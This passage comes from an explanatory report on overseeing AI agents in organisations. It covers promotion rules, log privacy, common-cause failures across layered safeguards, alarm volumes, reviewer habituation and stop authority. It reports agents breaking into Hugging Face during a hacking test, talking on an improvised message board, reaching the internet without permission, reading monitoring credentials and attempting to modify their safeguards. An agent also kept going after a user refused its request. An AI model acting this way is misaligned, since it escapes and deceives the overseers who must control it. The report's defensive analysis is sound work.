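Before an agent can be promoted, it needs human approval, results from stress or adversarial tests, a stable area of work and a way to reverse the promotion. Where the stakes are material, it also needs independent validation. The promotion lasts for a limited time, after which the agent must qualify again. Repeated pressure on its limits or drift across the population can lead to demotion as quickly as a violation can. An agent can therefore lose authority because of a joint result even if its own contribution was ordinary.

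Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) sets numerical requirements for promotion in a similar scheme, with four levels named after human jobs. An "Intern" may only read and report for at least two weeks. A "Junior" recommends actions for at least four weeks, and people must accept more than 95% of its recommendations before it can act alone as a "Senior". After eight weeks without a critical incident, a Senior can become a "Principal", which works autonomously within its area. Each promotion also requires security checks, evidence of business value and sign-off. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

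The numbers make promotion easier to audit, but they can mislead. A tired reviewer who approves everything gives an agent a perfect acceptance rate. Eight weeks without an incident are also weak evidence if the agent took few actions. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, 300 independent actions without an incident are compatible with a true incident rate of up to about 1%. Requiring a minimum number of relevant actions and testing reviewers with some deliberately bad recommendations would provide better evidence than time alone.

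### The privacy cost of pooled records

All this monitoring depends on detailed records. Narayanan and Nagaraj want the full reasoning, tool results and output of every run logged, and a bank would typically keep these logs for seven years. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), warns that such logs can amount to profiles of the employees who use agents. They can also include data about people unrelated to the task, such as the other guests when an agent looks up one name on a guest list. The Santander researchers warn that an institution could turn monitoring built to detect discrimination into surveillance of workers or customers.

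An employer may legally need an agreement with staff before monitoring them with AI, but the agreement does not by itself make the monitoring lawful. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises employers in Germany to expect employees' representatives to have a say when an AI system can monitor behaviour or performance. National Law Review reports a ruling by the EU's highest court that such an agreement cannot legalise data processing that the EU's data protection law forbids. An agreement may also be too general. CMS's *If a required works agreement is missing* (2026) describes an Austrian case in which an employer had an agreement on staff data, but it did not cover the feedback tool in question, and the authority found a violation.

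The AEPD recommends logging only what traceability and security require, replacing names with codes and setting expiry dates. It also suggests that components shared by several processes, such as a language model, record only the origin and type of each request, with the content kept in each process's own log. This limits the damage from a leak but makes it harder to notice confidential data moving between processes.

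Another way to protect privacy is to report only totals. *Clio* (2024) describes a system in which AI assistants remove personal details from conversations and report only groups above a minimum size. *Urania* (2025) criticises these protections as heuristic and proposes a formal guarantee through differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that one person's data barely affects the result. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) applies the idea to a system in which the provider sees only anonymised totals.

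Noise is a particular problem for fairness monitoring. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) warns that it can hide small but meaningful effects in minority groups, and that totals cannot support the review of individual cases. With a common strict setting, the noise on a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. That is negligible among 20,000 applicants, but in a group of 20 it moves the approval rate by about seven percentage points, more than the five-point gap that ARIA's monitor was supposed to enforce. Measuring often makes the problem worse because each measurement uses up part of a fixed privacy allowance.

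A lender can avoid some of this conflict by calculating exact approval rates inside the system that already holds the group data and sending only the results to the control layer. Investigators would open individual records only after an alarm and for a stated reason. In the invoice case, they would need to see the session where the agent changed the bank details, but not a year of the accounts clerk's work.

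## Testing whether the layers work together

An organisation's control layer has several safeguards, such as rules on tool calls, monitors across agents, a language model that reviews unusual requests and people who approve large payments. Even if each does well in its own test, their joint protection depends on how often they miss the same harmful action, which separate tests cannot measure.

### When miss rates multiply

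Suppose three checks examine every payment and each misses 10% of the fraudulent ones. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of fraudulent payments get past all three.

Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses come from one shared cause. For example, all three might compare the account number with the same supplier record, which the agent has just changed. That cause alone lets through 2% of frauds. Each check also misses another 8% for reasons of its own, so the joint miss rate is approximately

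0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205

This is about 2%, twenty times the first figure. Adding more checks with the same weakness hardly helps, while removing half of the shared cause nearly halves the rate:

| Checks, each missing 10% | Share of misses with a common cause | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.1% |
| 3 | A fifth | 2.05% |
| 4 | A fifth | 2.00% |
| 10 | A fifth | 2.00% |
| 3 | A tenth | 1.07% |
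| 3 | All | 10% |

The multiplication comes from layers of protection analysis, a method that chemical plants use to estimate how often an accident will get past all their safeguards. Engineers multiply the expected frequency of a dangerous event, such as excess pressure in a tank, by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed. They may count a safeguard only if it works independently of the others and of whatever started the event.

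The beta-factor model from reliability engineering corrects for shared causes. Beta is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause, and it is 0.2 in the example. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of the Large Hadron Collider, Sakharov (2026) notes that even a small common-cause share can account for most of the cases in which two barriers fail together.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the model to AI systems that review other AI systems. Each component that the reviewers share with the system under review has some probability of making them all miss a fault. If γ is the probability that at least one shared component does so, and q is the probability that a reviewer otherwise misses the fault, then k reviewers all miss it with probability

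γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

As k grows, the second term approaches zero and γ remains. If a shared model causes joint misses in 2% of cases, and shared logs and shared hosting each cause them in 1%, γ is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 4%. Adding more similar reviewers cannot bring the miss rate below that.

Reviewers that share no components can still fail together, because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A list of shared components therefore gives an incomplete estimate of how much the reviewers' failures overlap.

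### What AI safeguards have in common

Ghanem and Al-Bander list the components that AI systems often share: the model family, the data used to align the model, the tools and connectors, the guardrails and the hosting. A company's own records and staff belong on the list too.

| Shared component | How several safeguards fail at once | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A misleading invoice deceives both the agent and its AI reviewer | Make one of the checks a fixed rule or a person |
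| Data | Every check trusts the same altered supplier record | Confirm new bank details with the supplier through a known telephone number |
| Logs | A gap in one feed blinds both the session check and the drift monitor | Compare the feed with the payment system's own records |
| Administrator | One mistaken change loosens every threshold | Give one safeguard a different administrator |
| Hosting | One outage stops every check | Run a simple backup limit elsewhere |

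Sakharov's remedies for physical barriers follow the same principle. The barriers should differ in what they measure, the technology they use, their signal paths and their power sources.

Some shared weaknesses originate in training, which a company can't control if it rents its models from a developer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making models safe with seven conditions under which they might fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are all cheap and fit current training methods, but all three might fail under the same five conditions. One of these is that a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour.

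Other combinations overlapped less. In AI debate, two models argue before a human judge, while representation engineering alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Of the seven conditions, only the possibility that a model generalises dangerously from its safety training clearly threatened both. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument and includes no measured failure rates, so it can't be used to estimate beta, but it is a reason to ask what two safeguards have in common.

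### Measuring joint misses

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap directly by testing a set of 174 fixed rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions. A correct check would block 560 of these actions.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
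| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge only halved the misses of the first, while the rules cut them by almost nine tenths. Yang converts such results into the number of independent checks that would give the same protection:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1. With a beta of 0.2, the three payment checks would be equivalent to 1.7 independent checks.

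Buying the second judge from another company made little difference. A pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was worth only 1.26 independent checks.

A check's standalone accuracy was also a poor guide to what it added to the other checks. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges together already stopped every additional action it caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions, yet it caught two or three that each group of three judges had let through. A buyer should therefore ask what a product catches that the existing safeguards miss.

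The fixed rules are not a general solution. They were not written for cloud systems, and they missed 52.9% of actions involving them. On a set of risky programs from another research team, every check missed most cases, and the overlap between rules and judges was about midway between none and complete. The main test also did not include anyone adapting their actions to get past the checks. Yang detected no overlap between rules and judges in the main data, but did not establish that they are independent.

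An organisation can repeat the measurement on its own systems, but it has to run every check on the same harmful test actions, even after one check has blocked an action. Otherwise it can't tell whether the later checks would have missed that action. By the rule of thumb used for incident-free periods, showing that fewer than 0.1% of harmful actions get past every check takes about 3,000 varied test actions, each caught by at least one check.

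The result also depends on what counts as a stop. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as stops and 9.8% if they did not, and this choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. The lower figure is fair only if the reviewers read the requests. A test report should give both figures. It should also give the model version behind every verdict, because in 50 of 112 batches one of Yang's judges ran a different version from the one requested.

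Real incidents also tend to involve several layers. *The CASE Framework* (2026) classified public incidents with agents and found weaknesses in the agent's control loop in 85% of them, in engineering operations in 79% and in supervision in 69%. But incidents that one safeguard stopped rarely become public, so these figures cannot show how often safeguards fail together.

### Why coverage can matter more than accuracy

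Multiplying miss rates makes sense only for safeguards that can replace one another. Other parts of a layer all have to work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a care robot with three layers that work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. If their failures never coincide, all three work at once only 77% of the time. The figures are illustrative, and the paper notes that estimating how often all three fail at once requires full records of the robot's runs.

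A control layer must receive an action before it can stop it. A layer that receives 70% of harmful actions and catches 95% of those stops 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of all harmful actions. Catching 99% of the harmful actions it receives would raise this to 69.3%. Receiving 90% of harmful actions would raise it to 81%, even if the layer caught only 90% of those.

This calculation assumes that harmful actions are equally common among the actions the layer covers and those it doesn't. They may be more common outside the layer, because nobody has examined the permissions of unregistered agents.

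Missing coverage is also a shared cause of failure. If all three payment checks sit at a gateway that receives 70% of payments, every check misses the other 30%. The joint miss rate is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.0205, or about 31%, and perfect checks would lower it only to 30%. Connecting the remaining payment routes would therefore reduce this company's misses far more than adding a fourth check.

Vendors may use "coverage" in another sense. Tallam defines mediation coverage as the share of the seven mediation points at which the layer can intervene. A layer that checks only the final tool call therefore scores one seventh, even if it receives every payment. A buyer should ask for both this score and the share of payments that reach the layer.

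### Late alarms and gradual erosion

A safeguard can detect a harmful action and still fail because the response comes too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One of the methods it uses, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is used to map who can give which commands and what information they receive, and then to identify ways a command could be missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon.

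One result was that a shutdown command can arrive after the agent has done the damage, even when nothing is broken. The warning may wait in a queue, or the person responsible may recognise the danger at once but have to follow a slow approval procedure. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a review time of 30 minutes. The coverage is excellent, but a coding agent can do a great deal in half an hour. Because such monitoring runs after a session ends, the warning may also arrive after the company has adopted the code.

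Suppose an agent pays a fraudulent invoice every two minutes. The monitor flags the payments after 30 minutes, a manager takes 15 minutes to decide what to do, and the agent's credentials keep working for another 10. The agent makes about 27 payments in those 55 minutes. A rule that holds payments as soon as the monitor flags them would prevent those made in the last 25 minutes, while a more accurate monitor would not reduce the total.

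The second method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for harm that arises from ordinary variation in people's work when no single part has failed. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns:

- **Controls drift together.** One group sets the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the alarm thresholds. Under pressure to work faster, it grants exceptions and removes alarms that have never caught anything, so every control weakens in the same direction.
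- **A new model makes old controls unsuitable.** The agent's behaviour changes overnight, while the monitor's settings still fit the previous model.
- **The agent's work becomes the standard.** Tests and documentation increasingly contain the agent's own code and judgements, so its systematic mistakes start to look normal.
- **Explanations influence reviewers.** A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code tends to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code independently.

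Drift is particularly damaging because it raises both the checks' miss rates and the overlap between their misses. If a year of exceptions doubled each payment check's miss rate to 20%, and half of those misses came from the same lenient policy, the joint miss rate would rise from 2% to 0.10 + 0.10³, or about 10%, though no single exception would appear to have caused the increase. A joint test is therefore valid only for the rules and models in place when it is run, and the organisation should repeat it after every model change and at fixed intervals.

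The patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues based them on a model of how public documents describe the work, not on observation of a working company. Another team might have built a different model from the same documents. They also found that the documents often name no one responsible for maintaining the rules behind the controls, which would make drift harder to notice. FRAM assumes that everyone involved is trying to do the job well, so it does not cover an agent that changes its behaviour to avoid monitoring. That limit matters because OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal coding agents can inspect the code of their safeguards and attempt to modify them.

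### What to measure and how to practise

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* proposes that field tests of ARIA measure the costs of containment as well as the violations it prevents. Combined with the operating figures that Carlucci and colleagues recommend, its list gives a workable set of measures:

| Measure | What to report | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions covered | Actions the layer received, divided by actions the target systems recorded | Compare the layer's records with those of the payment, email and database systems |
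| Joint miss rate | Planted violations that every check missed | Run all checks on the same test set |
| Time to containment | Median and longest time from the first violation to the agent's last harmful action | Unannounced exercises with test accounts |
| Size of the violation | How far and for how long a result exceeded its limit | The same exercises |
| False containment | Healthy agents that the layer restricted | Review past containments and replay harmless runs |
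| Lost work | Unfinished tasks, customers' waiting time and staff hours | Compare similar workflows with and without the layer |
| Exceptions | Number and age of exceptions to the rules | Monthly count |

False containment should be measured both as a share of all containments and as a share of all healthy agents. Suppose a layer quarantined 12 of a company's agents in a quarter, and 10 of them were healthy. Then 83% of its containments were wrong, but if the company had 200 healthy agents, only 5% of them were quarantined. The first rate affects whether staff trust the alarms, and the second determines much of the lost work.

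Tallam adds another measure, the share of actions that the layer sends to people. This share should stay within a target range, because a very low share may mean that important actions go unreviewed, and a high one exhausts the reviewers. Knowing the number of requests per reviewer makes the upper limit easier to set.

A planted violation might be a payment to a fictitious supplier from a test account that cannot send real money. Staff should submit it through every route that reaches the payment system, including file imports and standing orders, because testing only the main gateway does not show whether the controls cover the other routes.

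Fault injection, which ARIA's validation plan also includes, tests the safeguards themselves. On a test copy, engineers switch off one component at a time, such as the log feed, the reviewer's model or the decision point, and note which safeguards fail at the same time. This can reveal shared causes of failure that no diagram shows. It also tests whether payments wait and harmless searches continue, as the rules for outages require.

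In a containment exercise, the organisation should separately time how long it takes to detect the problem, get the alarm to a person, make a decision, and stop the agent's credentials from working. A total time of 55 minutes, for example, would not show whether to buy a faster monitor or shorten the approval procedure.

Exercises should also go beyond the worst case in the plan. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov recounts that the flow was substantially higher than in the worst accident an earlier risk analysis had considered credible, and that engineers revised their protection measures afterwards. A company that has practised quarantining one agent could try quarantining every agent that uses a particular model.

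Lost work is the hardest item to measure, because an organisation cannot observe what its agents would have done without the layer. The Santander researchers propose matched comparisons of similar workflows run with different controls. They want the hypotheses fixed in advance and outside partners free to publish the results, since an institution that tests its own system has a reason to find that it works. They also say a company should narrow or reject their architecture if it cannot measure the joint outcomes it cares about, if important actions bypass the layer, if monitors are too slow, or if containment does unacceptable harm to customers or the business. Thresholds for these conditions should be set before the first test, so that the results cannot influence them.

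### The layer as a single point of failure

A central layer can itself become the largest common cause of failure. Tallam acknowledges that an attacker who controlled the decision point would control every decision, and that this "would be catastrophic". An ordinary mistake can have similarly wide effects, as Google's outage showed.

An auditor could expose a takeover by rerunning old decisions, though not in time to stop the first harmful payments. This works only if the records are protected by something outside the decision point, such as keys that its administrators do not hold.

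Running several copies of the layer helps when a machine fails, but not when a rule is faulty, because every copy applies the same rule. A company can reduce that risk by trying each new rule on a small group of agents first and keeping the previous version ready.

Splitting the layer into separate systems helps less than it appears to, because the systems can still fail together if one group sets the policies for all of them, as in the first FRAM pattern. Splitting also leaves nobody with the full history needed to notice such a failure. It is better to keep the central layer and add a few simple limits that do not depend on it. Sakharov describes this arrangement at ATLAS, one of the collider's detectors, where a dedicated safety system can shut down equipment independently of the software that normally controls the detector.

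For payments, the equivalent might be a daily limit at the bank, which only the finance director can change. If the layer misses 2% of frauds and the bank's limit independently misses 10%, together they miss 0.2%. The limit would also still apply while the layer was out of service. It doesn't depend on information about agents or plans, and it is small enough to test completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

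The layer also concentrates power over people, because whoever writes its rules can decide which departments' agents may work and whose activity the company records. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* proposes involving several groups in writing the rules and registering changes in advance so that nobody can revise the rules silently. The paper concedes that these measures make the distribution of power visible and open to challenge but don't settle whose values should prevail.

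They also warn that a company could adopt all the governance documents without following them in practice, and use them to make risky agents look acceptable. Drills offer some protection against that because they check whether a planted payment actually goes through. But the people who run the layer should not be the only ones who choose the tests, because they may choose tests they expect it to pass.

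## Deciding who responds to an alarm and who can stop a system

A containment exercise can measure how long a decision takes only if someone is responsible for making it. Before the first alarm, an organisation has to settle who receives alarms, what information that person sees, how long they have to respond and what they may do without approval.

### The fixed structure and the working process

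Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into an architecture and a process. The architecture is the part that an organisation can draw on paper before anything happens. It has a task layer, which contains the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under, and an oversight layer, which contains the people who watch over the task, their tools and their own rules. The oversight layer usually needs further division into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. For the agent that pays invoices, it might look like this:

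| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Payments reviewer on duty | Engineer responsible for the agent | Compliance officer |
| What they watch | Payments on hold | Alarms and errors over several weeks | Whether approvals and records meet legal duties |
| What they can do | Refuse a payment or pause the agent | Change a rule, a threshold or the model | Require changes or suspend use |

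Each of these people repeats the same process: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the effect. Anyone who finds a problem they cannot fix passes it to another layer. For example, a reviewer who refuses three payments to newly changed accounts in one morning should report the pattern to the engineer, who can change the rule.

Oversight can fail in practice even when its structure is sound. To monitor a system, overseers must receive the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, the willingness to act and an available action whose drawbacks are acceptable. A reviewer who recognises a fraud but needs a manager's permission to hold the money can monitor but not intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that such overseers are responsible for preventing harm without having the power to do so, and can become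 scapegoats.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two people could be officially appointed as overseers without either being clearly responsible. These trials suggest that the template helps people find gaps, but the researchers did not measure whether it prevents harm. They also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, partly because of the volume of alarms.

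### How many alarms people can read

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, so it raises 9 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Spending five minutes on each alarm would take about 417 hours a day, or about 70 people reviewing for six hours each.

Only one alarm in 557 is true, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. Catching every harmful action would add one true alarm a day, while halving the false-alarm rate would save 208 hours of review.

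The company could add a second filter, such as a language model that reads the whole session before anyone sees the alarm. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Daily review | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | 5,000 | 417 hours | 90% |
| Monitor and second filter | 8.1 | 100 | 9 hours | 81% |

The second filter makes human review feasible, but it misses almost one more harmful action a day. The company can limit the damage by sending alarms about irreversible actions straight to people. If these are 1% of the original alarms, reviewing them all takes about four more hours.

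Alarms arrive day and night, on average one every 13 minutes, so nine hours of work a day still requires more than one or two reviewers. If reviewers work from nine to five, an alarm just after five waits until morning. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, once holidays and illness are included. The person on duty would spend 38% of the shift on alarms, which leaves some room for bursts of alarms.

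The 81% figure also depends on reviewers recognising every true alarm they receive. If they recognised only half, the company would catch about 40% of harmful actions.

### Approval by habit

Most of the evidence on how carefully people review agents comes from programming, where agents often ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

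Based on the published counts, the testers would have added little to the automated check. The check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands and the testers refused only 6 of those, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people protecting their own systems may do better. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product. Still, the gap between the testers and the automated check is wide enough to be a reason against any design that relies mainly on a person to approve or refuse commands.

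Knowing the risks does not seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, the share was 70%, compared with 43% among the rest. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. A training session about past incidents is therefore unlikely to be enough to make people review actions closely.

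Scrutiny can also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues could not measure whether the agents' code improved, so some of the change may be justified trust. They recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

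*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. A refusal, like an approval rule, should therefore cover the effect of a command as well as the command itself.

### What the reviewer sees and may do

People have more time to consider each approval request when there are fewer of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two common ways to reduce the number. Users can approve a whole plan instead of each step, or they can let an agent work without asking inside a sandbox, which Anthropic says cut requests by 84%. The paper warns that a sandbox helps only if somebody has configured it correctly, and that an "always allow" button widens what the agent can do without making this obvious. Users do seem to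 pay more attention to plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. However, they may often reject them because they dislike the approach rather than because they have noticed a danger.

The person reviewing a request must also be able to understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script authorises whatever the script contains.

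An alarm about the fraudulent invoice should therefore give the reviewer the facts that matter to the decision:

- **Effect:** 18,400 euros will go to an account that the agent entered four minutes ago.
- **Origin:** The account number came from an outside email.
- **Reversibility:** The bank may be unable to recall the money.
- **Time:** The payment stays on hold until somebody decides.

The layer should take these facts from its own records, not from the agent's explanation. The reviewer should be able to refuse the payment and pause the agent without asking anyone, because a mistaken pause only delays a bill. A second person should have to approve releasing the money to a new account, since a mistake there may lose the money.

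The deadline for responding to an alarm depends on what happens while the reviewer decides. A held payment can wait until the reviewer reaches the supplier by telephone. If the agent is still working elsewhere, the reviewer needs a short deadline, after which the control layer pauses the agent automatically.

### Keeping reviewers competent

Reviewers need to know the work well enough to recognise a bad decision, but when agents do the work, reviewers lose the practice that keeps their knowledge fresh. Gaube and colleagues cite research on the loss of skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. They add that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting an AI system's output quickly.

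*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* proposes three controls. The organisation measures staff's competence before it automates their work, gives them regular exercises on realistic cases, and requires a minimum amount of practice and periodic recertification. It can easily miss the chance to apply the first control, because once agents have taken over the work, nobody can measure how well people did it before.

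A lender could apply this by having each analyst decide 20 old applications a month without seeing the agent's recommendation. It could also plant harmful cases among the daily alarms to check whether reviewers still read what they approve. Five planted cases a day would take 25 minutes to review. The lender would need to collect results over time, because a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted cases might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

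### The Hugging Face incident, date by date

Trained reviewers are of little use if their findings do not reach someone who can act. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives enough dates to trace what each group in the company knew and when. The account of the early decisions is OpenAI's own, because the outside investigators examined only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

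| Date | What happened | Who knew | Who could stop the tests | What did not reach the right people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an improvised message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI names nobody | The existence of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call responders | On-call staff advised that a stop was not required; OpenAI does not say who had the final word | The significance of the agents' messages |
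| 5 July | After an outage, an alert led responders to a break-in with administrator rights | Incident responders | Responders took the affected service offline | The importance of the earlier signs |
| 7 July | The tests resumed | OpenAI does not say who took part in the decision | OpenAI names nobody who approved the restart | The same signs, which the leaders handling the incident had still not understood |
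| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Security responders | Responders, who began to stop the tests that day | The link to Hugging Face, which OpenAI found on 20 July |

On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly identified the agents' message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff then decided the test did not need to stop. A network scan may have looked like normal activity in a test of hacking ability. A rule that treated unapproved communication between agents as a reason to stop might have changed the decision, but a more accurate monitor would not have.

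After the July alert, responders removed the exposed credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service. These steps addressed the service's security but not whether the agents would try again. The test still contained 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on the message board were among them. On 8 July, one day after the restart, agents reached the internet and set up a new board.

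How an incident is labelled can determine who responds to it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a separate episode in which agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI treated it as misalignment, meaning that the agents pursued something their developers did not intend, whereas the Hugging Face case followed an ordinary security procedure. An incident can be both misalignment and a security problem, and then the people who repair servers and the people who study models' behaviour need to see the same evidence.

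The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

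Stopping everything took longer still. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but it found another version in use and stopped that on 29 July. A stop order can leave systems running if the list of systems it covers is incomplete.

### OpenAI's new response rules

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The company now plans a central procedure that sets out which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve a restart.

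At OpenAI, the most severe alerts already page staff at any hour, and those staff can end an experiment themselves. If teams cannot prove within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to stop tests automatically when nobody answers, and to halt every test of a given type at once.

The 30-minute rule changes what responders have to prove. On 27 June they had traced the alert to real activity and could not have dismissed it as false, so the new rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. If responders had been paged immediately on 19 July, a pause half an hour later would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

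OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company made that estimate in hindsight, after studying the incident, and an earlier page helps only if someone acts on it. If a company pauses work whenever responders cannot clear a severe alert in time, and they miss the deadline on a quarter of two such alerts a day, it would pause about 180 times a year. If most of those pauses proved unnecessary, staff would press for exceptions, so the severe category has to stay narrow.

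### What a usable stop rule contains

Stop authority is the recognised power of a named person or role to halt an AI system. A company can write it down in five parts, here for the agents that make payments:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Named role | The payments duty manager may stop every payment agent without asking anyone |
| Deputy | The finance systems manager takes over if the duty manager has not answered within 10 minutes |
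| Trigger | An agent sends money to an account it changed itself, or tries to alter the control layer |
| Time limit | The agents stop after 30 minutes unless somebody has shown that the alarm is false, or after 20 if neither manager has answered |
| Condition for restart | The company has found and removed the cause, a planted repeat of the violation has failed, and two people have approved |

The rule should name a role rather than a person, because people change jobs, and a rota should show who holds that role at any hour. The deputy needs the same access and should carry out some of the drills, or they may discover during an incident that their password does not work. The trigger should be an event that software can record, because a trigger such as "serious misbehaviour" would require the on-call staff to make the same judgement that went wrong in June.

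The rule must also specify the technical response. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, its guidance for developers, says that setting up an alert does not turn on automatic stopping. When OpenAI's monitor blocks a request, the developer's software should send no further actions from that conversation, avoid retrying automatically, and keep the records. For a payment agent, the rule should also name who withdraws its credentials and who finishes or cancels any payments it has started.

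Stopping should be easier than restarting. The person with stop authority should face no penalty for a mistaken stop made in good faith, because a manager who expects blame will wait for certainty. At least one of the two people who approve a restart should have no deadline that depends on it, and the agents should return with less authority at first. Before approving a restart, both people should ask everyone who has reported odd behaviour by these agents what they saw and whether the repaired fault explains it. At OpenAI on 7 July, that would have meant asking the team that noticed the message board in May and the responders who traced it in June.

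## Assigning ownership inside an organisation

A company can name a duty manager who may stop every payment agent and still not know who may rewrite that rule, or who answers for the money if the manager acts too late. All of these people might reasonably say that they "own" the control layer. The word covers five jobs, which the invoice agent can illustrate:

| Job | What it involves | Possible owner |
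|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Deciding that new bank details need a second approval | Payments policy manager |
| Running the software | Keeping the decision point in service and connecting new agents to it | Platform engineering |
| Accepting the risk | Deciding how much fraud the company will tolerate, and answering for the losses | Finance director |
| Holding the power to stop | Halting the agents when a trigger occurs | Payments duty manager |
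| Checking the others | Testing whether the rules, the software and the people work as intended | Internal audit |

The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models makes a similar distinction. Companies that sign the code must clearly assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

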